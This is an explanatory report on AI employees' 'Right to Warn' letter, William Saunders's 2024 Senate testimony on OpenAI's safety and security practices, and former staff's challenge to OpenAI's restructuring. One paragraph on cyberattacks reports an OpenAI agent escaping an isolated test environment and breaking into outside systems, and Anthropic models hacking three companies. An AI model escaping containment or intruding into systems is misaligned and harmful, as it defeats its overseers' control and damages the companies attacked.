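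It's less clear that companies would keep quiet as a result. Altman has long argued that releasing AI to the public early is the best way to find its flaws. A few days before the letter, OpenAI voluntarily published an account of how covert influence operations, including Russian ones, were using its models. But that report was about other people's misconduct, and a company has much less reason to announce that it cut its own safety tests short. The signatories claimed only that they couldn't rely on all the companies to share such information voluntarily.

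The signatories were largely right that AI companies had weak legal duties. In a July 2024 letter to Altman, U.S. senators described the safety promises that the companies had made to the White House a year earlier as voluntary. The one binding rule was in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report their safety test results to the government. It covered only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, probably more than any company had used for a released model. The European Union had just approved its AI Act, but the act's duties for general-purpose models didn't apply until August 2025.

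The claim about confidentiality agreements was true but left out what people risked by breaking them, which Hilton explained. The contracts that staff signed on joining OpenAI had allowed the company to take vested equity from anyone it dismissed for "cause", which included a breach of confidentiality. OpenAI had recently dropped that term, but it could still dismiss people for a breach and sue them for damages.

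Beth Barnes, who had left OpenAI and founded METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, thought contracts were only part of the reason critics kept quiet. In a comment that thezvi reproduced, she also blamed the informal power of the laboratories, which could become less keen to collaborate with a critic or make life harder for the critic's colleagues. Many researchers also want to be seen as neutral experts, not campaigners. If Barnes is right, critics might still keep quiet even if a company accepted everything in the letter, because a laboratory can stop answering someone's emails without enforcing a contract.

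The letter was broadly correct about whistleblower law. California protects workers who report a violation of any law or regulation to the government or within their company. But it doesn't protect workers who disclose a serious public danger that breaks no law, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. Lawfare's *A Right to Warn*, a 2025 podcast episode with Charlie Bullock of the same institute, treats this as a significant gap.

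Employees could sometimes get around the gap in whistleblower protection. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*, a policy paper, describes staff who have to rely on a patchwork of state laws or try to tie their concerns to securities regulation. An employee has to work out whether her concern is covered before she speaks, and she can lose her job if she gets it wrong.

Governments could narrow the gap by making more of the dangerous conduct illegal, so someone could accept all five premises and still think ordinary safety regulation was the right remedy. The signatories wanted employees to be able to speak until that regulation existed.

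The signatories also wrote that some of them reasonably feared retaliation. On the day the letter came out, Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of the Superalignment team, described his dismissal in a podcast interview. He said that he had written a memo about OpenAI's weak defences against espionage and shared it with the board after a major security incident. According to him, human resources gave him an official warning for this, and when OpenAI later dismissed him, it told him that the memo was the reason he was being fired rather than warned again.

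OpenAI said it fired him for leaking information in a planning document he had shared with outside researchers. He said he had removed anything confidential first. The company told The New York Times the following month that the concerns he raised had not led to his dismissal. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but a colleague who heard his story would have had reason to hesitate before writing to the board.

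### The four principles

The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders explained each principle in terms of the kind of information it would let staff share.

| Principle | What the company would promise | What staff could share, according to Saunders |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Criticism | Not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity | Opinions and public information |
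| 2. Anonymous reporting | To help set up a process for reporting concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation, in which staff can verify that they are anonymous | Confidential information related to the concern |
| 3. Open discussion | To support a culture in which staff can raise concerns about its technology, including in public | Confidential information related to the concern, except trade secrets and other intellectual property |
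| 4. Going public | Not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed | Any confidential information related to the concern, but no more than necessary |

Companies can define confidential information so broadly that it covers everything they haven't published. Saunders gives the example of a company whose staff openly say at work that they don't care whether its AI makes fair decisions. An employee couldn't repeat this outside the company, although a competitor would learn nothing from it about how the technology works. The principle on open discussion is meant for cases like this.

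He also had specific views on how the anonymous process should work. His example of a bad process is a phone line to a single board member who can tell which employee is calling and might cover up anything embarrassing. In a good process, the report goes simultaneously to every director, to a regulator if the matter falls within its powers, and to a technical expert at a government body that doesn't regulate the company. The outside recipients would keep the details secret but could say publicly that they had received several reports about a company and thought it was behaving irresponsibly.

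The fourth principle depends on whether such a process exists. Suppose an engineer learns that her company will spend one week instead of three testing whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The model is due out in two months. The company has only the kind of telephone line that Saunders criticised, so she has no adequate process. She can go straight to a journalist, and the company has promised not to punish her for revealing the test schedule.

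If the company sets up the better process before she discovers the problem, she has to try it first. In one of Saunders's examples, the company has 30 days under its policy to reply and explain how it will deal with the concern. If she hears nothing by then, she can talk to a reporter, as long as she reveals as little confidential information as possible. If she ignores the process and posts an angry thread about the model's inner workings, the principle doesn't protect her.

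This gives a company that wants to avoid leaks a good reason to build a reporting channel that works, because if it does nothing, its staff can go directly to the press. Saunders thought nobody should ever need to go public if the other processes were fair and responsive.

But the signatories didn't say who decides whether a process is adequate or when it has failed. In practice the employee would have to judge this herself, and the company could disagree and dismiss her. Thirty days would also be far too long if the model were coming out the next week.

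The letter was also vague about trade secrets. Staff could already share other confidential information under the principle on open discussion, so the fourth principle adds most if it covers trade secrets as well. Saunders read it that way. This would matter if, for example, an employee couldn't show that a safety monitor doesn't work without describing how it works. But the fourth principle doesn't mention trade secrets, and a company would surely have argued that employees still couldn't share them.

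### How OpenAI responded

OpenAI didn't commit to the principles. A spokesperson said in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. The company also pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and its new Safety and Security Committee, which it said was run by board members and safety leaders.

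Neither of these was what the signatories had asked for. A hotline run by OpenAI doesn't send reports to a regulator or an independent organisation, and the company didn't explain how callers could check that they were anonymous. Altman sat on the committee with three board members and five engineering executives, according to SiliconANGLE's *In public letter, former OpenAI researchers urge increased transparency on AI risks* (2024). An employee who thought Altman was releasing models too quickly would have been complaining to a group that included him.

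Google declined to comment to The New York Times, and Anthropic didn't immediately reply to The Washington Post. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan cited the Times report about the group when they wrote to Altman about safety at OpenAI.

### The lack of specific allegations

Newton sympathized with the signatories but was disappointed by what they had to say. He warned that anyone hoping for "jaw-dropping allegations" wouldn't find them. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in The New York Times was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Newton thought people who sign such letters fail to connect their general fears to their companies' actual products and decisions. He expected sceptics to treat the letter as further proof that the pessimists had no evidence.

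He also said this was because the signatories' contracts forbade them to say more. Kokotajlo made the same point on the Times podcast *Hard Fork*, which Newton co-hosts. When the hosts pressed him for examples, he said that it was "tricky" because he was still bound by confidentiality agreements. He added that the public evidence was enough to understand the dangers of AGI without knowing OpenAI's secrets.

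If public evidence is enough, as that last answer suggests, it's not obvious why employees need a right to reveal confidential information. The best reply is that public evidence can show that AGI would be dangerous in general, but not whether a particular company skipped a particular test.

TheWrap's *AI Employees Should Have a 'Right To Warn' About Looming Trouble* offered another reply. On this view, the staff who left OpenAI were worried that the company, as it then operated, might overlook future dangers, but they hadn't seen a secret, unsafe breakthrough. Such a worry can be correct even if it is hard to turn into a headline.

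Later reporting supported some of the signatories' concerns. Microsoft eventually confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to the Indian news outlet Madhyamam, which drew on an investigation by The New Yorker. The company ran the test without clearance from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. In *OpenAI #16*, thezvi also counts the story as confirmed. Kokotajlo's one specific complaint was therefore essentially true, but it reflects worse on Microsoft than on OpenAI, which had reportedly advised against the test. Hilton objected that the incident was then "kind of completely ignored".

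A second case involved OpenAI directly. On the day of the letter, Hilton praised the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy for testing models for catastrophic risks, but warned that the teams applying it might have little recourse if they got too little time to do the work properly. In July the Washington Post reported, in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal, that testers had squeezed the framework's evaluations of GPT-4o into a single week despite complaints from employees. OpenAI had released GPT-4o in May, three weeks before Hilton's warning. He may have had it in mind, but outsiders could not have known this from what he wrote, and the Post's reporters called the letter "cryptic".

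In September, Saunders (2024) also testified to a Senate committee that for long periods hundreds of engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced systems, including GPT-4.

Newton was right that the letter gave readers very little to check, and he was careful not to conclude that the signatories had nothing specific to report. That would have been wrong, because some of the specifics existed in June 2024 and became public only when someone took the risk of talking to a reporter or a senator.

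### The case against allowing leaks

Joshua Achiam, a researcher who had stayed at OpenAI, made the most detailed criticism of the letter. He agreed that whistleblowers needed some form of protection and that public discussion of the risks was critically important. But he thought the letter was a serious error because its fourth principle would in effect give safety staff "carte blanche" to reveal confidential information whenever they judged it right.

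Achiam gave two main reasons. One was security, since confidential information from a leading AI laboratory can be dangerous in the wrong hands even if the person who discloses it means well. The other was trust, because he argued that the laboratories had always let their staff voice worries about AI in public, with their leaders' support, on the understanding that nobody would share confidential information. If safety researchers claimed a right to share it, he argued, product teams would stop inviting them to meetings and the researchers would have less influence over what the company released. He thought the signatories should have asked only for protection for discussing risks without disclosing confidential material.

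Amanda Askell, who worked at Anthropic, disagreed about the meetings. She said that colleagues had sought her views on ethical concerns before launches, knowing that she might delay or stop the release. They didn't want to launch something with a serious problem, and they trusted her to be reasonable. Her account is evidence that a company can welcome an employee who objects to a launch, but she was describing objections she made inside the company. Her colleagues might have been less willing to invite someone who planned to take her objections to a newspaper.

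"Carte blanche" was an exaggeration. The signatories accepted that staff should use an adequate process first and shouldn't release confidential information unnecessarily. Achiam's narrower proposal has a serious drawback because it would protect people who repeat what is already public, while the main reason to listen to employees is that they know things the public doesn't.

His better point was that, until a company built an adequate process, the only limit on disclosure would be the employee's own judgement of what was necessary, which might be wrong. A researcher who published details of a flaw in a model's safeguards could help people exploit it before the company fixed it.

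The blogger thezvi supported the first three principles but thought the fourth would do more harm than good as written. He doubted that any company's promise not to retaliate would be credible, and thought the threat of leaks would itself cause a lot of damage. In an extreme case, he wanted employees to break the rules and accept the consequences. Kokotajlo had done this, without revealing any secrets, when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. Thezvi still thought it reasonable to ask companies not to sue or blacklist people for raising the alarm.

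Under his alternative, an employee who is right about a danger could still lose her job, and the people with the most to lose would be the least likely to speak. Saunders replied to this sort of objection by pointing to the companies' incentives. If staff can never safely go public, a company can design its reporting process to bury every concern.

Both men thought that staff should be able to take confidential concerns to a competent body outside the company. If a regulator could receive such reports in confidence, employees would seldom need to go to journalists, and companies would have less reason to fear that their secrets would reach competitors. No American regulator had that job in June 2024. The recently created US AI Safety Institute had technical staff who could have understood a report about a dangerous model, but it had no power to make a company act on it.

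## William Saunders's testimony to the Senate

William Saunders, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, testified under oath to the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law on 17 September 2024, three months after the publication of the Right to Warn letter, which he had signed. He attached the letter to his written statement and made several specific claims about OpenAI. Two years later, most of those claims can be checked.

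### The hearing and its witnesses

The subcommittee had held five hearings on AI since May 2023, when Sam Altman testified at the first. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the sixth and last. Josh Hawley of Missouri, the senior Republican, remarked that the executives who had testified before always seemed to have a large financial interest in their rosy predictions (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*).

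Helen Toner sat on OpenAI's nonprofit board from 2021 until the crisis of November 2023. She told the senators that policymakers tend to treat AGI as science fiction or marketing, while many people inside the companies think they could build it within 10 or 20 years, and some think they could do so within one to three. In *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024), she also called current safety methods "bandaids, not fundamental fixes".

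Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher then working at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, explained why safety staff rarely gain much power. Companies don't promote people for preventing bad headlines, and nobody can prove that a disaster would have happened without the safety staff's work.

David Evan Harris had worked on civic integrity and responsible AI at Facebook and its parent company, Meta. He described a story he knew people told in at least two very large technology companies. In the story, regulators are a bear chasing the industry. The bear eats the slowest runner, so each company only needs to be a little better than the worst one.

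Blumenthal was the only senator who questioned Saunders directly. Hawley focused on Toner, and the others mostly asked about deepfakes, privacy, licensing and the government's shortage of technical staff. No senator followed up on Saunders's most alarming claim, that hundreds of engineers could have stolen GPT-4.

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied all six hearings and concluded that the industry's view of AI dominated them. She argues that senators came to treat the technology as inevitable and its benefits as almost proven, and neglected present harms such as discrimination and environmental damage.

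This criticism applies only partly to Saunders. He wanted binding rules, but he spoke mostly about systems that didn't exist yet. Mitchell was more sceptical. She said she didn't know what human-level intelligence would mean for an AI system and doubted that AGI was a sensible goal. Harris thought the disagreement hardly mattered for policy, because researchers who feared human extinction wanted nearly the same laws as he did.

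### Three years at OpenAI

Saunders joined OpenAI in 2021 and worked on the alignment team that later became the Superalignment team. He summarised his work online in *William_S's quick takes*. He began with scalable oversight, which means finding ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work they can't easily check. His group used language models to point out mistakes in other models' answers, so that a human judge would know where to look, and published a paper on this in June 2022.

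He then helped develop a method that uses one language model to explain what the internal parts of another respond to. After that he managed four people who studied how these parts behave in context. OpenAI released their tool, the Transformer Debugger, in March 2024, about a month after he resigned.

The Superalignment plan depended on both kinds of work, so Saunders could tell the senators from experience that his team "had to figure it out as we went along". He had less direct knowledge of the company's biological testing and had to rely largely on what OpenAI published about it.

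Saunders resigned from OpenAI on 15 February 2024. Quartz reported that his name was missing from the fullest public copy of the letter in which OpenAI staff demanded Altman's return in November 2023. That copy had 702 signatures and the final letter had more than 730, so he may have signed late. He later said on a podcast that he used to ask himself whether OpenAI was more like the Apollo programme or the Titanic. Tangermann wrote in *Safety Theater* that Saunders quit because he didn't want to work for "the Titanic of AI".

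### AGI in as little as three years

Saunders thought it plausible that someone could build AGI, by OpenAI's definition, in as little as three years, which would mean by September 2027.

At the end of the hearing, Blumenthal asked the witnesses to guess when AI would be as smart as people. Saunders said he had put the chance of something "catastrophically dangerous" within about three years at 10% or more, but that it would probably take longer. He added that many people inside OpenAI talked about similar odds.

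Saunders's claim is fairly modest. Giving AGI a 10% chance of arriving by September 2027 means expecting that it won't, so its absence then wouldn't show he was wrong. He was mainly arguing that a company that believes in such odds should prepare for them, and that OpenAI wasn't doing so.

Forecasts made in 2026 still differ widely. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, gave a 30% chance that an AI system would build its own successor without human involvement by 2027, and about 60% by the end of 2028, The Decoder reported in May 2026. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. As of July 2026, the community estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032.

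*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports much later forecasts. For this paper, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters, who are people with strong forecasting records, in the spring of 2026. Assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

Some of this gap comes from definitions. The institute asked about a system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is a higher bar than OpenAI's definition. Clark was talking only about AI research. The institute has also written that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Saunders's three-year timeline is still at the fast end of the range, but many people building these systems would take it seriously.

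### The gold medal in programming

Saunders's evidence for rapid progress contained a mistake. OpenAI had announced o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, five days before the hearing. Saunders told the senators that as a teenager he had spent years training for a prestigious international computer science competition, almost certainly the International Olympiad in Informatics, and that OpenAI's new system "leaps from failing to qualify to winning a gold medal".

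OpenAI's o1 hadn't won a gold medal under the contest's rules. The company's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes how it gave a version of o1 extra training in programming and entered it in that year's olympiad. Like the human contestants, the model had ten hours for six problems and could submit up to 50 answers to each. It scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile, just short of a bronze medal.

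The gold came from a separate experiment in which OpenAI let the model submit 10,000 answers to each problem, 200 times the limit of 50, and it scored 362.14, above the gold threshold. The extra attempts help so much because the marking system identifies the correct programs. The model then only has to write a correct program once, whereas with 50 attempts it also has to work out which of its many candidates are likely to be correct. OpenAI estimated that its method for choosing them added nearly 60 points compared with submitting at random.

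Saunders was wrong about what the system had achieved, as OpenAI's announcement made clear, but he was right about where AI capabilities were heading. OpenAI later found that an early version of o3, a general-purpose model, could score high enough for a gold medal on the 2024 problems without relaxed limits or strategies designed for the contest.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal level score*, OpenAI then entered the 2025 olympiad with general models and the normal limit of 50 submissions, and only five of the 330 human contestants scored higher.

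### Biological weapons and cyberattacks

Saunders called o1 the first system to show steps towards biological weapons risk, because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. He was repeating almost word for word OpenAI's finding that o1 could help experts with the "operational planning" of reproducing such a threat. OpenAI rated the risk as medium, on a scale from low to critical. It had rated GPT-4o as low.

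The rating mattered commercially because OpenAI's rules at the time allowed it to release only models that it rated medium or lower after adding safeguards (OpenAI, 2024). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as medium risk for persuasion and bioweapons*, OpenAI said it chose medium because the experts whom o1 could help already knew a great deal, and people without that knowledge couldn't use it to create a biological threat.

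*OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, an online post from soon after the launch, questions the second half of this reasoning. It points out that a test showing that o1 helps trained experts more than Google does can't establish whether o1 also helps novices. This supports Saunders's broader warning that developers could miss a dangerous capability if they didn't test rigorously, but it doesn't show that o1 was more dangerous than OpenAI believed.

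The risk did grow, by OpenAI's own assessment. In July 2025, ten months after the hearing, the company treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" for biological and chemical risk. It said this was a precaution and that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

Saunders had told Blumenthal that OpenAI wasn't ready for such models. He said it would first have to secure them against theft, and then solve jailbreaking, in which users word prompts to get a model to ignore its safety training. OpenAI had made progress on jailbreaking. On one test that used the most effective known jailbreaks, an early version of o1 scored 0.84 out of 1 for safety, compared with 0.22 for GPT-4o. But a score of 0.84 isn't reassuring if a failure could help somebody make a weapon.

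He also warned that AGI could carry out cyberattacks by itself. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) describes how an OpenAI agent escaped from an isolated test environment that month and broke into several outside systems, including Hugging Face's. OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off for the test. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had hacked three companies after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the models connected to the internet. These attacks came within two years of the hearing, though the damage fell far short of the catastrophe Saunders had in mind.

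### Who could have taken GPT-4

Saunders said that he and hundreds of other engineers could have stolen GPT-4 during long periods of his time at OpenAI, though he didn't claim that anyone had. Stealing a model means copying its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers and remove its safeguards.

He also said this could happen at a company that said it took security seriously because one of OpenAI's goals was "maintaining research velocity", which made it reluctant to adopt secure systems that would slow researchers down or give them more work. He thought that if another government stole a powerful model before anyone understood its dangers, two countries could end up in a standoff, each afraid that the other would use it.

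Two accounts indirectly support Saunders's claim that hundreds of engineers could have copied GPT-4. Leopold Aschenbrenner says he made a similar complaint in his memo to the board. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of staff discussions, but had not reached the systems where the company builds its models. These accounts make it more plausible that security was poor in general, but they don't confirm Saunders's specific claim.

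That claim still rests on Saunders's word, which carries some weight because he testified under oath and had worked at OpenAI as an engineer. But he didn't give dates or technical details, and no public account shows how long the gaps lasted or when OpenAI closed them.

### Release dates and safety work

Saunders claimed that OpenAI had helped pioneer tests for dangerous capabilities but had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor". When Blumenthal asked whether the company's incentives favoured safety, Saunders said it would often set a release date and start telling customers about it before deciding how much safety work to do. He said the amount depended on the time left and on office politics.

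Toner described the same problem, saying that at some companies the launch date determines how much safety work staff can do beforehand. She gave two previously reported examples involving OpenAI: Microsoft's unapproved release of GPT-4 in India, and the hurried launch of GPT-4o a day before a Google event. She also noted that OpenAI had reassigned the expert it hired to run its Preparedness team.

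Hawley then read out Altman's 2023 testimony that OpenAI tested extensively before each release, consulted outside experts and built in robust safety systems, and asked Toner if it was accurate. She replied that one could accurately describe the company's activities that way, but that the real issues were how much was enough and who decided. Her answer was more useful than a simple accusation, because a company can do everything Altman listed and still do it too quickly.

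OpenAI said it took "no shortcuts in our safety process" for GPT-4o and had tested the model extensively, according to The Decoder's *AGI system could be built in as little as three years*. But this doesn't address the employees' complaint that the tests for catastrophic risk had taken only a week.

OpenAI seems to have given outsiders more time with o1. OpenAI (2024) reported that outside experts had access to versions of the model for about six weeks, from early August to mid-September. However, they often worked on earlier versions, and o1 went on sale on 12 September, so their testing seems to have continued until the launch or slightly past it. The record for 2023 and 2024 therefore supports Saunders on GPT-4o but is less clear on o1.

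### The Superalignment team's resources

Saunders said that the Superalignment team's leaders and "many key researchers" had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. Anonymous sources also said that OpenAI had refused the team's requests for chips, but the company never published the allocation figures that would confirm or refute the shortage.

Saunders was slightly imprecise about the resignations. OpenAI dismissed at least two researchers, Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024, accusing them of leaking. Many of the others were still at the company, on other teams, after the leaders left.

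### What he asked Congress to do

Saunders called for a clear point of contact in government for employees, legal protection for whistleblowers, testing by outside evaluators before and after release, and an independent oversight organisation.

When Blumenthal raised whistleblowing, Saunders said an employee doesn't know which part of the government understands a particular problem and can act on it. He also repeated the letter's point that the law should cover risks to society, not only illegal conduct. He said OpenAI's exit agreement had made him aware of the problem.

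Toner and Mitchell agreed with him, and Mitchell suggested that companies explain whistleblowing to new staff during orientation. Luskin (2024) noted in *Need for Whistleblower Protections in Artificial Intelligence Industry* that Toner, Saunders and Mitchell had all asked for protections in their opening statements. Luskin worked for the law firm behind the SEC complaint about OpenAI, so she had an interest in the subject.

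Saunders's proposal on testing was more detailed than his written statement. Evaluators would test each model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. A company would face extra requirements only if its model had one of these capabilities. Companies had begun to adopt voluntary policies of this kind, but no law enforced them. Saunders feared that a company that had spent billions of dollars on a model would find a reason to release it anyway.

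When asked whether rules would hurt innovation, Saunders said a large AI disaster would do much more harm. He compared it to Chernobyl, after which governments cut back on nuclear power. His argument is strong if disasters are reasonably likely and testing would prevent them.

### What Congress did

Blumenthal told the witnesses that he and Hawley would have the text of a bill ready "very, very shortly". A year earlier, they had published a framework for AI legislation that included licences for developers of high-risk AI and an independent oversight body. They introduced a bill on AI testing in September 2025, a year after the hearing.

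Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). The proposals below come closest to what Saunders wanted, but none had become law by the start of December 2026.

| Proposal | Date | What it would do | Saunders's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | May 2025 | Forbid retaliation against AI workers who report dangers or security failures | Legal protection |
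| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | September 2025 | Require developers to put advanced models through a federal testing programme before release | Outside testing |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (draft) | June 2026 | Require outside audits of the largest developers twice a year | Outside testing |
| Secure AI Development Act | July 2026 | Set up a framework for testing models before release | Outside testing |
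| House bill on frontier developers | July 2026 | Require audits and transparency reports | Outside testing |

The whistleblower bill matches Saunders's request well. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it covers both failures that could let outsiders steal AI technology and a company's failure to respond to a specific danger. An engineer who reported the gaps he described would therefore have a good claim to protection.

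The draft Great American Act would also stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Many safety advocates disliked this condition. The two July proposals, from Senator Mark Warner and from a bipartisan group in the House, followed within weeks. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes the House bill as a stand-alone measure taken from the larger draft.

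Congress did least about the point of contact and the independent body that Saunders asked for. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill would put the testing programme in the Department of Energy, rather than in an independent oversight body like the one in their framework. In July 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was considering a new watchdog modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. That would be closer to Saunders's request, but the proposal came from the White House rather than Congress, and an industry-run body might not satisfy him because he had lost faith in the industry's judgement.

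It's hard to credit the hearing with any of these bills. Hawley and Blumenthal's framework was a year old when Saunders spoke, and Senator Chuck Grassley, who introduced the whistleblower bill, had already questioned OpenAI about its agreements in August 2024. The hearing may have helped win support for Grassley's bill. Three senators who attended, Hawley, Amy Klobuchar and Marsha Blackburn, cosponsored it after hearing three witnesses ask for much the same thing.

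The lack of legal protection also affected later witnesses. Saunders had already left OpenAI when he testified, so the company couldn't dismiss him. In September 2025 the same subcommittee held a hearing on child safety at Meta with help from six whistleblowers, four of whom stayed anonymous. *Grassley Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company Disregarded Child Safety Risks* (2026), from Senator Grassley's office, reports that he wrote to Meta in July 2026 about an allegation that it had since dismissed two of the four for cooperating. If the allegation is true, two people lost their jobs for helping the committee that was considering the whistleblower bill, while the bill was still waiting for a vote.

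## Former staff in the legal fight over OpenAI's restructuring

The attorneys general of California and Delaware had power over OpenAI because a charity controlled it. In December 2024, the company announced a plan that would have ended the charity's control. Seventeen former employees opposed the plan in April 2025, in a brief supporting Elon Musk's lawsuit, in a letter to the two attorneys general, or in both.

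### How the charity controlled the company

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015 because they didn't want a commercial company such as Google to build AGI. It raised $130.5 million from donors, far less than it needed, so in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary that could take money from investors.

The nonprofit kept control of the subsidiary by owning the company that managed it. Investors and employees signed an operating agreement that put the duty to OpenAI's mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. The agreement also capped investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the earliest ones, and gave the nonprofit anything above the cap. OpenAI reserved any AGI it built for the nonprofit, and its main investor, Microsoft, had no right to it. Sam Altman described most of these safeguards to the Senate in May 2023 as reasons to trust the company.

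Under OpenAI's December 2024 plan, the subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit. It would run the whole business, and the nonprofit would own shares in it and fund charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science.

OpenAI said that it needed to raise more money and that its unusual structure put off investors and recruits. *What OpenAI told California's attorney general* adds that investors had reportedly objected to nonprofit control since the board fired Altman in November 2023. OpenAI also had to restructure by the end of 2025 to receive all of a $40 billion funding round led by SoftBank, a Japanese investment company.

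### What outsiders could do

A charity has no shareholders to sue its directors, and members of the public usually can't sue on its behalf, so state attorneys general do. Kathy Jennings of Delaware supervised OpenAI because the nonprofit was a Delaware corporation, and Rob Bonta of California did so because it held its charitable assets there. OpenAI needed both to approve its restructuring, according to *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025). Anyone could petition them, but they didn't have to act.

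Outsiders could also ask the judge to accept a friend-of-the-court brief, a written argument from someone who isn't a party to the case. Encode, an AI advocacy group, did so in Musk's lawsuit in December 2024. Its *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2024) records that Musk's side consented and that OpenAI and Microsoft didn't.

Musk could sue in his own name because he had given OpenAI about $44 million and claimed that it had broken its promises to him. In March 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) refused to block the restructuring before a trial. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers offered Musk a faster trial because of the public interest at stake, The Hill reported. But she found that he had no standing to sue on OpenAI's behalf, so the attorneys general were much better placed than he was to defend the nonprofit.

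### The brief by twelve former employees

On 11 April 2025 Lawrence Lessig, the Harvard professor who had advised signatories of the Right to Warn letter, asked the court to accept a brief from twelve former OpenAI employees. They were Steven Adler, Rosie Campbell, Neil Chowdhury, Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, Gretchen Krueger, Todor Markov, Richard Ngo, Girish Sastry, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Jeffrey Wu. They could criticise the company more safely because it had released most former staff from non-disparagement clauses the previous May.

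The former employees mainly contributed evidence about what OpenAI had told its own staff. They said it had used nonprofit control to recruit people who worried about AI safety, and that some of those people had turned down offers from Google or Anthropic as a result, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*. Firstpost's *Ex-OpenAI staffers side with Elon Musk over firm's for-profit transition, file lawsuit* (2025) covers their account of a staff meeting in late 2020, where they said Altman stressed how important the nonprofit's oversight was for putting safety and public benefit ahead of short-term profit. Several senior researchers were leaving to found Anthropic at about that time, so he had a good reason to reassure those who stayed.

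The former employees also worried about a promise in OpenAI's charter, its 2018 statement of principles. OpenAI had promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The former employees argued that shareholders would want the opposite, and that the company might cut corners on safety to catch up.

In his own declaration, Markov called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to staff about the exit agreements, and wrote that OpenAI had used the charter as a "smoke screen" to attract idealistic people. The documents Altman signed don't establish whether he lied. Markov's claim about the charter has stronger support, because the December plan removed the nonprofit control that was supposed to enforce it.

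OpenAI didn't respond directly to his allegations about Altman. In a statement to Goldman (2025) for *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*, the company said, "Our nonprofit isn't going anywhere", and that OpenAI would have the same structure as Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work".

Markov worked for Anthropic, a competitor, which is a reason for some caution, but his OpenAI equity gave him a reason to want Musk to lose. The comparison with Anthropic is weak because Anthropic had never been a charity. Nobody had given it tax-exempt donations or joined it because a nonprofit was in charge.

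Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the brief. In a footnote to her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2025), dated 1 May, she wrote that it contained "factual assertions" and didn't help her resolve the legal issues.

OpenAI had asked the judge to dismiss Musk's claims before trial. At that stage a judge decides whether the plaintiff has plausibly described something the law forbids, not who is telling the truth, as a lawyer who worked on the former employees' brief explained on The Volokh Conspiracy (2025). So evidence that Altman had made promises to staff in 2020 couldn't help her answer that question.

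*Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied in Musk v OpenAI* notes that the judge had earlier accepted briefs from Encode and from Delaware's attorney general. But she was then deciding whether to block the restructuring, which was the subject of Encode's brief. It also suggests that what employees relied on might not matter much to a case about promises made to Musk. So the former staff had useful evidence about OpenAI's conduct, but they offered it at the wrong stage of Musk's lawsuit.

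In the same order, the judge dismissed several of Musk's claims, including express breach of contract, false advertising and racketeering. She let him pursue others, among them fraud, unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust, so OpenAI still faced a trial over whether it had betrayed its mission.

### The letter to the attorneys general

The former staff had more success with the attorneys general. *Not for Private Gain* went to Bonta and Jennings on 17 April 2025, and its organisers delivered it to OpenAI's board on 22 April, NBC DFW reported. They published it the next day with more than 30 signatories.

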